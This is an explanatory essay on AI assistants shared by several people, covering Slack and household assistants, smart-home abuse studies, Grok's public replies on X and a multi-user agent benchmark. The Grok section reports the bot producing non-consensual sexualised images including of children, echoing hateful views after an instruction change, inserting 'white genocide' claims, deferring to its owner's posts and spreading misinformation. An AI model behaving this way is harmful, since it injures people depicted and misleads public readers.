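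Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, two colleagues who are both users have equal rank, so the order of their messages matters. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, explicit instructions override implicit ones before order is considered. If only Ben has spoken, his request for conditions would override a guess that Ana wouldn't like them. Once Ana has objected, both wishes are explicit and the later one takes precedence.

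A developer who wanted a different result could move one person's messages to a lower level. Anthropic does something similar in Slack by having Claude read a restricted member's posts as context, or a bystander's posts as information about Ana's calendar task. In both cases, someone outside the model has decided who counts as a principal for the task, and the model only has to apply that decision.

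### Should the administrator come first?

Claude Tag gives administrators precedence over members in deciding what the agent can access. The best reason for this is that the organisation owns the code and the customer records and will have to answer for a leak, so it should choose who makes those decisions. A member's consent wouldn't be enough, because many of the files concern people outside the channel.

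Administrators can see a log of what Claude did and who requested each task, and Claude's actions also appear in each connected tool's own records. Because Claude acts under one identity, an administrator can revoke that identity if something goes wrong instead of searching dozens of personal accounts. If Ana starts a task, Ben redirects it and Cleo tells Claude to go ahead, a single name in the log could point to the wrong person. The Slack thread usually resolves this because it shows who wrote what, and Claude's code proposals link back to the thread they came from.

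Administrator precedence also makes what Claude can access predictable. A task that works for Ana on Monday will work for Ben on Tuesday, and members can look up the channel's connections on a settings page. The outcome of a task is harder to predict, because another member's next message may change the plan.

The main objection is that members have to live with settings they didn't choose. According to Anthropic's guide to the settings, ordinary members can see a channel's connections but can't change them. Suppose Cleo maintains the company's price list and lets only two people edit it. An administrator, who may not know about that restriction, could give the channel's Claude permission to edit the list, and then everyone in the channel could have Claude change it.

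Anthropic partly addresses this by letting organisations on the Enterprise plan appoint *channel managers*, who must belong to the channel and can manage its code repositories and credentials. Somebody who reads the channel every day is more likely to know about Cleo's price list than somebody in the IT department. But owners and administrators choose the managers, so members still depend on a person they didn't pick. Members who dislike the arrangement can work with Claude in direct messages, which protects their own tasks but doesn't stop colleagues from editing the price list through the channel.

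Employees already accept many rules of this kind, such as who gets a key to the building and who can open the payroll. An employer has a fairly strong claim to control its own files, much stronger than a flatmate's claim to control a shared speaker just because they registered it. The employer's claim is weaker when the dispute is about what the launch plan should promise. An IT administrator has no special knowledge of the client and probably isn't reading the thread. The organisation would do better to name a project lead in the channel's instructions and let that person decide when Ana and Ben can't agree.

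## Assistants shared by a household

An employer has a good claim to choose who administers a shared assistant, but at home the administrator is often whoever set up the speaker. Suppose Ana bought a smart speaker and a thermostat and connected both to her account. She lives with her partner Ben, her eleven-year-old daughter Mia and a lodger, Cleo. All four can talk to the speaker, but Ana has far more control over how it treats them.

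### Administrators, members and guests

Google Home, the app that runs Google's household devices, has two levels of access. An Admin can control every device and service, view camera recordings, remove other people, and delete the home. A Member can set up voice recognition and link personal services such as a music subscription, but can't add or remove people or devices. Admins can give a Member two more permissions. "Settings" gives access to all the device controls and the home's automations (actions that run on a schedule or when something happens). "Activity" gives access to the history of the cameras and locks and of who was at home. A child under 13, or under the local age of consent for data, joins as a Member with both permissions off.

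If Ana makes Ben an Admin too, each can remove the other, so in a quarrel whoever acts first keeps the controls. If Ana removes herself, the others lose access to the thermostats, locks and cameras she set up, but the speakers keep working.

A household's settings determine what guests can do with a shared assistant. Gemini for Home, the AI assistant that is replacing Google Assistant on Google's speakers, filters sensitive topics for guests by default, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. The household's managers also decide whether guests and children may search the video history by voice. When a guest asks for a song, the speaker plays it from the music service of the first person who set up voice recognition, according to Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*. That is the person who set up the device.

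Amazon builds its system around accounts, and Alexa+, the newer version of its assistant, can't switch between them. Amazon therefore recommends either that every adult in the family upgrades or that the household registers all its devices to one primary account and creates a profile there for each person. It suggests choosing the account that already has the most devices and routines, which will often belong to the person who buys the most gadgets. According to Amazon's *What Are Alexa Profiles?*, a profile from another account gets no individual treatment on the device, even if both accounts belong to the same Amazon family, so Ben needs a profile inside Ana's account to get individual treatment on her speaker.

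### What voice recognition can and can't divide

Once the speaker recognises a voice, it can answer some questions differently for each person. Ana and Ben can each ask about their day and hear their own calendar. They can also have different default music services. Amazon says its version, voice ID, lets Alexa+ pick songs to suit the person asking rather than based on what the household has been playing.

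Recognizing who is asking is enough when the answer affects only that person. When it affects others too, as when Ben's music plays in the kitchen while Cleo is there, the assistant needs a rule for settling conflicts. In practice, it usually follows the latest command or somebody's earlier settings.

| Request | Can voice recognition tailor it? | What settles a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| "What's on my calendar?" | Yes | Nothing to settle |
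| "Play some music" | The choice of song, but everyone in the room hears it | The latest command |
| "Make it 22 degrees" | No | The latest command, until an automation runs |
| "Use a different voice" | No, in Gemini for Home | The latest change in the app |
| "Order more coffee" | It can limit who may order | The account holder's purchase settings |

A new command to the thermostat replaces the old one, even when the new command comes from an automation. Suppose Ana has set the heating to drop to 19 degrees at ten every night. If Ben asks for 22 at a quarter to ten, he gets it for only fifteen minutes. To get it for longer, he must ask again after ten every night. Anyone who can edit automations can therefore override other people's settings without having to keep asking or be in the room. In Google Home, the people who can edit automations are Admins and any Members to whom an Admin has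 given the Settings permission.

The assistant's voice has also become a joint choice. In *Custom Gemini voice for each user in the home*, a thread on Google's support forum, Chucky44 complained that when one family member picked a new voice, it changed for everyone. Under the old Google Assistant, each person could have their own. Another user, MarkoScata, had used four different voices to tell whether the smart speaker had recognised the right person, which helped the family notice when the assistant was about to use somebody else's information.

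The household can change the voice back, but switching to Gemini for Home is permanent. One person can opt in for everyone in the household, including people who may never have opened the app. The switch also applies to any compatible device the household adds later.

Purchases follow the account holder's settings more strictly. Amazon warns that linking two adult accounts as a family authorises the use of the payment methods on them. The account holder can limit voice orders to chosen people whose voices Alexa recognises, and can also require a four-digit code, as described in Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa*. The voice limit doesn't cover digital purchases such as Kindle books and Prime Video, according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*. Ana could use it to stop Mia from ordering a toy, but not from renting a film.

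Assistants also store facts about the household as a whole. Ask Home, the chat feature in Google's app, can save a favourite colour and later set the living room lights to it. But according to Google's *Learn more about Ask Home*, only administrators aged 18 and over can use it for more than a quick search. If Ana is the only administrator, the preferences saved for the whole household are the ones she chose to enter.

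### CC, a family assistant with its own account

Google has tried a more equal arrangement with CC, an experimental agent that began as a morning briefing for one person. Shane (2026) announced the shared version on 17 September 2026 in *The new CC, an AI agent built for families*. It is open to adults in the US with personal Google accounts, and there is a waiting list for new users.

CC has its own Google account, and up to six people can share things with it much as they would with a friend's account (Oberoi, 2026, *This Google AI experiment wants to become your family's unpaid intern*). It has access only to what they choose to send. They can forward single emails or have it receive everything from a chosen sender, such as a school.

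Suppose Mia's school emails Ana about a museum trip, and Ana has arranged for CC to get all the school's messages. CC puts the date in the family calendar and fills in the permission slip. If it needs a detail it doesn't have, such as a doctor's phone number, it asks. The trip then appears in the morning brief, "Your Day Ahead", which is the same for every member, according to HelenTech's *Google、AI エージェント「CC」を米国で家族・グループ向けにも拡大* (2026). CC doesn't submit forms or make payments by itself, so Ana or Ben has to send the slip.

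This is a sensible way to handle access, because Ben doesn't have to open his whole inbox to Ana and nobody has to run the family's business through one person's account. It protects people less well when their information is in someone else's inbox. If a clinic emails Ana about Ben's test results and she forwards the email, CC has received only what a member chose to share, but Ben didn't make that choice. Mia can't choose what is shared because she is too young to join, though her school trips may fill half the brief.

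A single brief raises the same problem, since Ben sees the same brief as Ana, including any mention of the surprise party she is planning for him. She can be sure of keeping the secret only by keeping the party out of CC. Blake (2026) reports in *Google Turns CC Into a Family AI Agent* that CC answers only members of the group and won't share information or act outside it without permission. This protects against outsiders but doesn't settle whose permission CC needs when Ana wants it to send Ben's phone number to the football club.

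Leaving the final click to a person prevents some expensive mistakes, such as CC paying for the wrong summer camp, but it doesn't resolve a disagreement about which camp to choose. If CC has filled in the form for the camp Ana prefers, she can submit it before Ben has read the morning brief.

The launch coverage doesn't say who can remove a member or correct what CC remembers about the family. Oberoi and HelenTech report that up to six people can manage CC, but neither mentions a head of the group or a procedure for removing anyone. Google's other products have different rules for removal, so they don't suggest an obvious answer. According to Google, the family manager decides who is removed from a Google family group, which shares subscriptions and storage. In Google Home, any Admin can remove people.

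CC's memory will matter more as it grows, and Oberoi expects CC to learn things like a family's usual groceries and favourite restaurants. In the earlier version for one person, the user could correct CC by replying to its email. But deleting a message from Gmail did not remove it from CC's memory, and Google Labs' *CC* told users to disconnect from the service to clear their data fully. If the family version kept both rules, Ben could overwrite Ana's correction with another reply, and erasing one embarrassing fact could mean erasing everything the family had taught CC. With a log of who added each fact, Ana would at least know whom to ask.

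### Wabi's chat for each plan

Wabi, a service from Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, lets people share an assistant for a particular activity. It opened the shared assistant to the public on 19 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats*. For a trip, one person starts a conversation and invites the others who are going. Wabi can help plan the trip and build a calendar or tracker inside the chat for everyone to use. What it can do depends partly on which accounts each person has connected, which may include email, a payment card or a bank account.

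Keeping each plan in its own chat makes it easier to limit who is involved. Cleo can join the conversation about the kitchen rota without joining the one about Mia's school. CC suits ongoing work, such as tracking school emails, while Wabi suits a plan with a clear set of participants. Neither design provides a way to settle disagreements, such as when two people want different holidays. In Wabi, the person who has linked a bank account may have an advantage, because the assistant can act on that person's choice.

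### What researchers found in shared smart homes

The best-known studies of power in smart homes are several years old and concern simpler devices, but they explain how the installer becomes so important. In *Who's In Control?* (2019), Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner studied 18 people who lived with others in smart homes, combining interviews with experience sampling, in which participants answer short questions during their ordinary days. The person who installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and fixing them. Parents and children also negotiated over the use of the devices.

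Geeng and Roesner heard few complaints about privacy between people living together. They suggested that this might be because most of their participants had brought the devices home themselves. This is a serious limitation, because asking the person who brought a device home is a poor way to find out what the rest of the household thinks of it.

Eric Zeng and Roesner tested possible remedies in the same year, in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*. They built a phone app that could restrict control of a device according to where someone was, let one person supervise another's use, and notify residents about what others had done. Seven households used it for a month. They rarely used the restrictions, largely because they trusted each other and found ordinary manners sufficient. This suggests that people who get along usually don't want to manage permissions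 for the devices they share, though seven households are too few to establish how common that is. Zeng and Roesner also deliberately studied homes that were generally not in conflict, so their result gives little guidance for homes where residents no longer trust each other.

*A Stalker's Paradise*, a 2018 study of domestic abuse by Diana Freed and colleagues, drew on 89 participants, including survivors and professionals who help them. Many abusers needed no technical skill because they used the normal screens and passwords of accounts and devices that they owned or could get into. Security designers usually try to keep strangers out, which doesn't stop a partner who is logged in legitimately.

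In 2018 Nellie Bowles reported on abuse through smart home devices for *The New York Times*, after more than 30 interviews with victims, lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders. Abusers had used apps to change the temperature, lights or locks remotely, sometimes after moving out. In 2023 Sophie Stephenson and colleagues interviewed 20 people with first-hand or second-hand experience of abuse through connected devices, collecting 39 instances and identifying 21 barriers to stopping it. Survivors struggled to prove what was happening, and those still living with the abuser had almost no safe way to act. These interviews show how the abuse works but can't establish how common it is.

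Under Google Home's current rules, an Admin can see when people come and go, change the heating remotely, and remove a partner who objects. Google notifies the person removed, which is useful but doesn't restore their access. Making both partners Admins is fairer in a good relationship, but in an abusive one it lets the abuser remove the victim first.

When deletion by voice is on, anyone with access to an Alexa device can ask it to delete the account's voice recordings, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. This protects a guest who regrets a remark, but it could also help an abuser erase evidence. Giving everyone equal power over a shared record therefore isn't automatically safe for the most vulnerable person.

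### Should whoever pays decide?

The first argument for giving the account holder control is that they are responsible for what the household does with the account. Google's rules for family groups make the family manager responsible for every purchase on the family payment method. It would be unreasonable to bill Ana for Cleo's orders without giving her a way to refuse them. Somebody also has to renew subscriptions and install updates, and having one clear owner keeps a household from arguing about every setting.

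This is a good argument about spending, but it doesn't justify giving one person control of a shared living room. Suppose Ana and Ben each pay half of a rent of 1,500 a month, and Ana spends another 250 on the speaker and thermostat. Over the first year, Ana pays 9,250 of a total of 18,250. If control were proportional to payment, buying the devices would raise Ana's share from 50% to about 50.7%. The account instead gives her nearly all the control, so anyone who believes that payment earns authority should object to this arrangement.

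Heating is a harder case because warmth costs money every day. If Ana pays the gas bill, she has a financial reason to prefer 19 degrees, and Ben doesn't. Ben could offer to pay the difference, and then both preferences would rest on comfort. But a partner who earns less or looks after a child full-time can't always afford to do that. It would be strange if Ben lost his say over the temperature of the room where he cares for Mia all day because that work left him unable to pay.

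A parent's authority over a child comes instead from being responsible for the child. Ana may restrict what Mia hears, and could do so even if a grandparent had paid for the speaker. That authority should shrink as Mia grows up. At eleven, Mia has a weak claim to choose her own content filter, but at sixteen she has a fairly strong claim not to have her comings and goings logged. Google turns off a young child's access to the activity history by default, but an adult with access can still look up the child's movements.

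Cleo's case is the clearest. She pays rent, and owning the thermostat doesn't give a landlord the right to know when she comes home. Her agreement might let Ana set the temperature within reasonable limits, but Cleo would need separate protection for her bedroom and personal data. Telling her to move out if she dislikes the hall camera is a poor answer, because finding another room could take months.

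Dividing authority by function would be better. The payer could control spending, each person could control their own calendar and voice data, and the people who use a room could decide its temperature together. There is some evidence that people think this way. In *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home IoT*, Weijia He and colleagues surveyed 425 people in 2018 and found that the access they wanted to grant varied greatly with who was asking and which of a device's capabilities was involved. Someone might let a babysitter turn on the lights through a speaker but not place orders with it. Some current controls, such as Amazon's purchase limits, allow this kind of division, but a single "Admin" label still bundles many unrelated powers.

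### Asking everyone before deciding

Dividing authority doesn't tell Ana and Ben how to make a shared decision about the heating. In 2025, Christine Lee, Jihye Choi and Bilge Mutlu proposed a way to do this in *MAP*, a system in which several language-model agents, each with a different task, help people who have conflicting preferences. The system draws on theories of conflict resolution and works in three stages: reflection, analysis and feedback.

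MAP might handle the thermostat in three stages. During reflection, its agents retrieve relevant information about each person, such as Ben's cold hands at his desk and Ana's worry about the bill, and check each other's work. During analysis, MAP identifies the conflict and proposes a resolution with its reasons, perhaps 21 degrees while Ben is working and 19 afterwards. During feedback, Ana and Ben see the proposal and can correct it. If Ben points out that he works late on Thursdays, MAP revises the plan.

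Lee, Choi and Mutlu evaluated MAP with 12 people. The results supported its usefulness and ease of use for resolving conflicts, but also showed that people need to be involved in checking the resolution and dealing with failures. This is encouraging for an early design, but a study of this size can't show whether a family would still use MAP after six months, or whether the family's quieter members would do better with it than with an ordinary thermostat.

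The old problem could return at the feedback stage. If only Ana receives the proposal because the account is hers, her corrections will decide the outcome. If both receive it and keep correcting it in opposite directions, someone must still decide when to stop. MAP would be tiresome for a dispute about tonight's music, where taking turns is quicker. It makes more sense for a rule that will last for months, such as the one that lowers the heating at ten. Ana and Ben would discuss it once, and Ben would no longer have to ask for the heat every night.

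## Grok's public replies on X

Since March 2025, strangers arguing on X, the social network formerly called Twitter, have been able to bring an assistant into the argument. A user replies to a post with "@grok" and a question, often just "is this true?" Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, then posts one answer under the question, where anyone on X can read it. The AI search company Perplexity runs a similar account.

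People mostly use Grok to react to what someone else wrote. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) collected 169,137 requests from March to May 2025, together with Grok's replies. In 79.8% of cases, the user had tagged Grok in an existing thread. Users asked for information in about 37% of the requests, asked Grok to verify a claim in 18%, and challenged a view or looked for arguments to support one in another 12.5%.

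### The asker, the target and the bystanders

Suppose Ben posts that burglaries in the city have risen by 50% since the new mayor took office. Cleo, who voted for the mayor, doubts it and tags Grok. Cleo is the *asker*, who wants a quick answer and may also want to win the argument. Ben is the *target*, who wants Grok to read his post fairly and confirm it if it is right. Anyone else who sees the thread is a *bystander*, who needs a reply they can understand without knowing Ben or Cleo.

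Only Cleo has given Grok an instruction, so an assistant aligned to its individual user would serve her. Ben has more to lose, because the reply judges his post in front of his own followers. Grok doesn't need Ben's consent to reply, though a human mediator would normally need it before starting.

If Cleo asks her question mockingly, a reply in the style she prefers will mock Ben. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News observed that Grok almost always mimics the user's tone and language, which is harmless in a private chat but can humiliate someone in a public thread. Tailoring the content to her would be worse. If she asks, "Isn't it true that the mayor has been tough on crime?", a reply that gives her the answer she wants will mislead any bystander who takes it for a neutral fact-check.

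Users often ask Grok to support their position. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) sampled 41,735 English-language interactions between August and November 2025 and used another language model to label Grok's role in each. Grok was an "advocate", supporting one person's position, in 19.4% of them. It was an "adversary", opposing the user, in 12.2%, and a "truth arbiter", deciding a disputed fact, in 11.2%. The researchers saw little flattery, and Grok often defended an answer that the asker disliked.

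Grok has sometimes fulfilled image requests that terribly harmed the people depicted. According to the technology site Techdirt, in late 2025 and early 2026 Grok publicly produced sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. This was clearly wrong without any subtle weighing of the asker's wishes against the target's. A fixed limit should have prevented it, and such limits have to protect people who never use the assistant.

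When a second user tags Grok in a thread on X, Grok posts a second reply and the first stays in the thread, whereas a second instruction to a thermostat replaces the first. The two replies may conflict. During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, Grok gave different users conflicting verdicts on the same AI-generated video of a damaged airport, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025).

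People who ask Grok questions may also have some control over which verdicts stay up. When Mei and colleagues looked for the replies again after 48 hours, they could retrieve only 85% of them. Spot checks showed that for most of the missing replies, the user's question was missing too. If deleting a question also removes Grok's reply, Cleo can choose whether a verdict stays up, but Ben can't.

### Most replies have few readers

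Few people see a typical Grok reply on X. In Mei and colleagues' sample, half of the replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, and three quarters had no likes. The posts that started those threads had a median of 39,304 views. Bobek and colleagues, using data from a few months earlier, found a median of 44 views per reply.

Timing explains part of the difference. Mei and colleagues found that users tagged Grok a median of 7.8 hours after the thread began, when most people had probably stopped reading. These users also had far fewer followers than the people who started the threads, and about half of the tags came deep in the thread, where casual readers seldom look.

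A few replies still reach many people. The mean was 147 views, about seven times the median. The researchers retrieved 35,375 replies after 48 hours, which together had about 5.2 million views. The less-viewed half had at most 20 views each, or about 354,000 in total, so the other half received at least 93% of the views. Grok was posting about 8,500 replies an hour in English, which at the same average comes to roughly 30 million views a day.

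Grok's reply is more likely to spread if the user asks early, asks directly under a popular post, or has many followers. Users also quote Grok's replies in later arguments, so a user who got a favourable reply could show it to all their followers long after the original thread went quiet.

Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, gathered a larger dataset of 1,098,394 posts in 182,707 threads. Grok's replies averaged 38.8 likes and people's averaged 54.5, excluding the post that began each thread. Within the same thread, Grok's posts drew an estimated 37.5% fewer replies than people's. But Grok's average of 38.8 likes is about fifty times the 0.78 that Mei and colleagues found. Mei and colleagues sampled in proportion to Grok's hourly use, whereas Migliarini and colleagues collected whole threads, which may have favoured popular ones. Their dataset is therefore better for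 comparing Grok with people in the same threads than for estimating how many people see a typical reply.

Grok can't predict whether only Cleo will read a reply, so it has to write every reply as though strangers will see it. Tailoring a reply to her would do little harm if no one else read it.

### Who asks, and how good the answers are

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) studied 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that users sent to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Members of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate. Professional fact-checkers and ordinary raters in earlier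 studies had also been more likely to rate Republicans' posts inaccurate, so the bots' ratings alone don't show bias against Republicans.

When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other false. Cleo could therefore ask both and repeat whichever answer suited her.

The team also compared the bots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings matched the professionals' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the professionals matched one another 64.0% of the time. In the revised September 2026 version of *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), which uses 188 posts, the Grok 3 model agreed with the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

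The professionals agreed with each other hardly more often than 57.9% of the time, so that figure isn't an accuracy rate. Because trained checkers disagree on about four posts in ten, the goal of being accurate doesn't always determine what Grok should write.

Renault and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,592 people in the US. Reading the bots' fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. On X every reply carries the bot's name, so bystanders, like those participants, know which bot wrote it.

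In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Those who had been warned that it was politically biased were harder to persuade. Bystanders who distrust Grok may therefore learn little from a reply even when it is right and fair.

### Does asking Grok prevent personal attacks?

An asker may also tag Grok, instead of correcting Ben herself, to avoid personal attacks. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that involved Grok. Each group had ten corrections on each of five subjects, including vaccines and election denial. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 people who wrote their own corrections (72%) had received at least one personal attack, while none of the 50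 who used Grok had.

A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a sample of 50 can't show that attacks never happen. The true rate among Grok users could be as high as about 7% and still plausibly produce none in 50.

A bigger problem is that the two groups did different things. Caramancion counted simply asking Grok "is this true?" as a correction. Somebody who asks a question hasn't told anyone they are wrong, and might have escaped abuse without Grok's help. Each correction also needed at least one reply to enter the sample. People who wrote their own corrections needed a reply from another user, but the selection criteria didn't rule out counting Grok's own answer as the reply for people who tagged it. Some of the 50 may have avoided attacks because no human replied to them.

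The study therefore shows that people who used Grok in these threads received less abuse, but not that Grok was the reason. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning volunteers to correct a post themselves, ask an open question or tag Grok. It should also record how the person being corrected reacts to Grok. Caramancion counted only attacks on the person making the correction, not anger directed at Grok. Mei and colleagues found that users criticised Grok in 7.9% of interactions.

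### One instruction reaches every reader

xAI places a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that users don't write, ahead of every conversation. It therefore affects every thread, unlike Cleo's question, which affects only one. Changes to the system prompt led to two incidents in 2025.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began mentioning claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including some about sport. xAI said the next day that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and monitor the replies around the clock.

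Publishing the prompts did not prevent a worse failure less than two months later, on 8 July, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code around the bot, not the underlying language model. The update had been active for 16 hours and included instructions to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply engagingly, as a human would. xAI said these instructions led Grok to reinforce views that users had already expressed in the thread, including hateful ones.

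Asking an assistant to match someone's tone is ordinary personalization, but here it made Grok repeat the worst opinions in a conversation to everyone reading it. At the average rate Mei and colleagues measured that autumn, Grok would post about 209,000 replies in 16 hours. Most of the July replies were presumably harmless, but no target or bystander could opt out of the new instructions.

An owner's views can also influence answers without any instruction. In the same month, the programmer Simon Willison found that the newest version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question, as Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) reported. xAI said that the model, having no opinions of its own, had looked for what the company or Musk thought so it could align with them. The company changed the prompt to discourage this.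 Musk has promised to make Grok "politically neutral" but has also pushed through hasty changes that had the opposite effect, according to *AI’s Political Architecture*.

### Faster answers, and sometimes only for subscribers

Grok's replies have become faster. Bobek and colleagues measured a median delay of 2.68 minutes in spring 2025. Wack and Warren, who studied 47,899 requests from January and February 2026, found a median of 59 seconds. But only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link, and another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. One reader may accept an answer without a source, but another who wants to challenge its figures needs to know where they came from.

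Grok's quick replies are least useful during breaking news, when nobody yet knows what happened. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, March 2026) reported that Grok had confidently spread misinformation about the Bondi Beach attack, the killing of Alex Pretti and the US strikes on Iran. X's head of product had started correcting it in public. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reported that Musk had recommended Grok for fact-checking shortly before it repeated false claims about the Iran war. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that manipulated content was more plentiful and travelled further in that war than in earlier conflicts.

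Wack and Warren report that by October 2026 X had also begun to limit Grok's replies to Premium subscribers when demand was high. Everyone can still read the replies, but at those times only subscribers can choose which posts Grok checks. If Cleo subscribes and Ben doesn't, she can ask Grok to check his post, but he can't ask it for a second opinion.

### Grok or Community Notes?

X has a slower system, Community Notes, that gives bystanders more influence. Volunteers write short notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Wack and Warren looked at 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about and found a visible note on 3.3% of them. The median visible note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok about the post.

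Ben might still prefer Grok. Community Notes can tell readers that a post is misleading, but its rules don't allow X to display a note saying that a post is accurate. Grok can confirm a post, and it judged 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict to be true. A target who is right can therefore benefit from a public check, though perhaps only twenty people will see it.

Grok and Community Notes may compete for volunteers' effort. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou on Community Notes activity after Grok's launch. In the first three months, people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than the earlier trend predicted. Other changes on X at the time could have contributed. If Grok did cause the drop, the people who asked it questions got quick answers, but other readers lost some of the notes that X displays prominently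 under a post.

### Accurate, balanced or acceptable to both sides?

In the earlier example, Ben claimed that burglaries have risen by 50% under the new mayor. Suppose the police recorded 400 burglaries in the year before the election and 600 in the year after, while burglaries nationwide rose by 45%.

If Grok aimed only for literal accuracy, it would reply, "True: recorded burglaries rose from 400 to 600." This would vindicate Ben, but bystanders may think the mayor caused the whole rise, when the city would have had 580 burglaries anyway at the national rate. Wack and Warren found similar disagreements in real checks, where some posts that Grok had judged true carried a visible note calling them misleading. Of those notes, 37.4% addressed the central claim's framing, context or lesser details rather than the claim itself.

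Critics blame the mayor for cutting police patrols, while the mayor's office blames a national trend. The comparison with the rest of the country favours the second explanation, but readers wouldn't learn that from a balanced reply that gave each side one sentence.

Grok could instead aim for a reply that both camps accept. Community Notes has a formula for this, which Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, used to study notes written by an AI. Raters call a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and the algorithm models each rating roughly as:

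$$r_{un}\approx\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the average rating and $i_u$ is how generous rater *u* tends to be. $f_u$ is the rater's viewpoint, which in practice runs from left to right, and $f_n$ is how far note *n* appeals to one side. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness score once the algorithm has allowed for raters' politics.

Suppose 80 of 100 raters support the mayor and the other 20 are critics. A note that includes the national comparison satisfies 90% of the supporters but only 30% of the critics, for a total of 78 raters. A note that gives only the city's figures satisfies 70% of each group, for a total of 70. If the two groups sit at +1 and −1 on the scale of viewpoints, the algorithm splits the first note's ratings into a shared part of 0.6 and a lean of 0.3. The second note has a shared part of 0.7 and no lean. The algorithm ranks the second note higher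 because its shared part is larger, even though the first satisfies more raters. This keeps the larger group from deciding the result, but it also favours a note that omits the most informative fact, the national comparison.

An AI can write notes that do well by this standard. Li and Bakker compared 1,614 notes their system wrote between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. In their model of the ratings, the AI's advantage was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Each group liked the AI's notes at least slightly better, but the gap between left and right grew from about 0.03 to 0.11, so making a text more acceptable to both sides doesn't necessarily bring them closer together.

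An AI that drafts a statement for a group can try out versions on the members first, but Grok can't collect ratings before it posts. Its public replies should put accuracy first, including any context that changes what a claim implies, and reserve balance for questions that the evidence leaves open. Grok should consider what readers will accept when choosing its wording, for example by leaving out the mockery, but not when deciding whether to include a relevant fact. For Ben's post, Grok could confirm the 50%, add the national figure with a source for both, and say that neither figure shows how much the mayor's policies contributed.

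Cleo may find that reply dull or wish it took her side. She can instead press the Grok button on Ben's post to open a chat on her own screen, then ask for an explanation in whatever style she likes.

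## Tests of AI agents that take instructions from several people

In ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, some conflicts between people are left to the model's judgment, and researchers have begun to test that judgment. The broadest test so far is Muses-Bench, which Yang and colleagues built alongside their analysis of why chat models assume a single user. They tested 26 models in office scenarios where people with different ranks, secrets and schedules share one assistant. The people are fictional, and in two of the three tasks another language model plays them.

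### A weighted sum with two hard limits

Yang and colleagues treat the assistant's job as choosing the best action from those the rules allow:

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal F}\ \bigl[w_1U_1(a)+w_2U_2(a)+\dots+w_NU_N(a)\bigr]$$

- $a$ is an action, such as a reply or a booking.
- $U_i(a)$ measures how well the action serves person $i$, one of $N$ people, given that person's role, rank and private information.
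- $w_i$ is the externally set weight on that person's interests.
- $\mathcal F$ is the set of actions that the organisation's policy permits, given the information that the group shares.

Under the policy, the assistant must never satisfy a junior person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone senior, or reveal private information to anyone the policy doesn't authorise.

In April 2026, Yang and colleagues used only the weighted sum, without these limits, so several junior people can together outweigh a senior one. Suppose a chief executive has a weight of 10, three engineers have a weight of 4 each, and everyone values getting their own request at 1. If the assistant can satisfy either the executive or the engineers, the weighted sum is 12 for the engineers and 10 for the executive, so the assistant chooses the engineers. The precedence rule prevents that choice, however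 many engineers there are.

### An order, a salary database and a meeting

In the first task, people of different ranks give conflicting instructions. A chief executive might tell the assistant to halt work on a new AI model and draft an announcement, while an engineer asks it to continue the work and post updates to a personal blog. The prompt lists each person's level of authority and includes an instruction to follow the person with more authority when requests conflict.

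Yang and colleagues score the model's choice of requests with a measure called F1, which penalises both accepting a bad request and refusing a good one:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{requests rightly accepted}}{\text{requests accepted}+\text{requests it should have accepted}}$$

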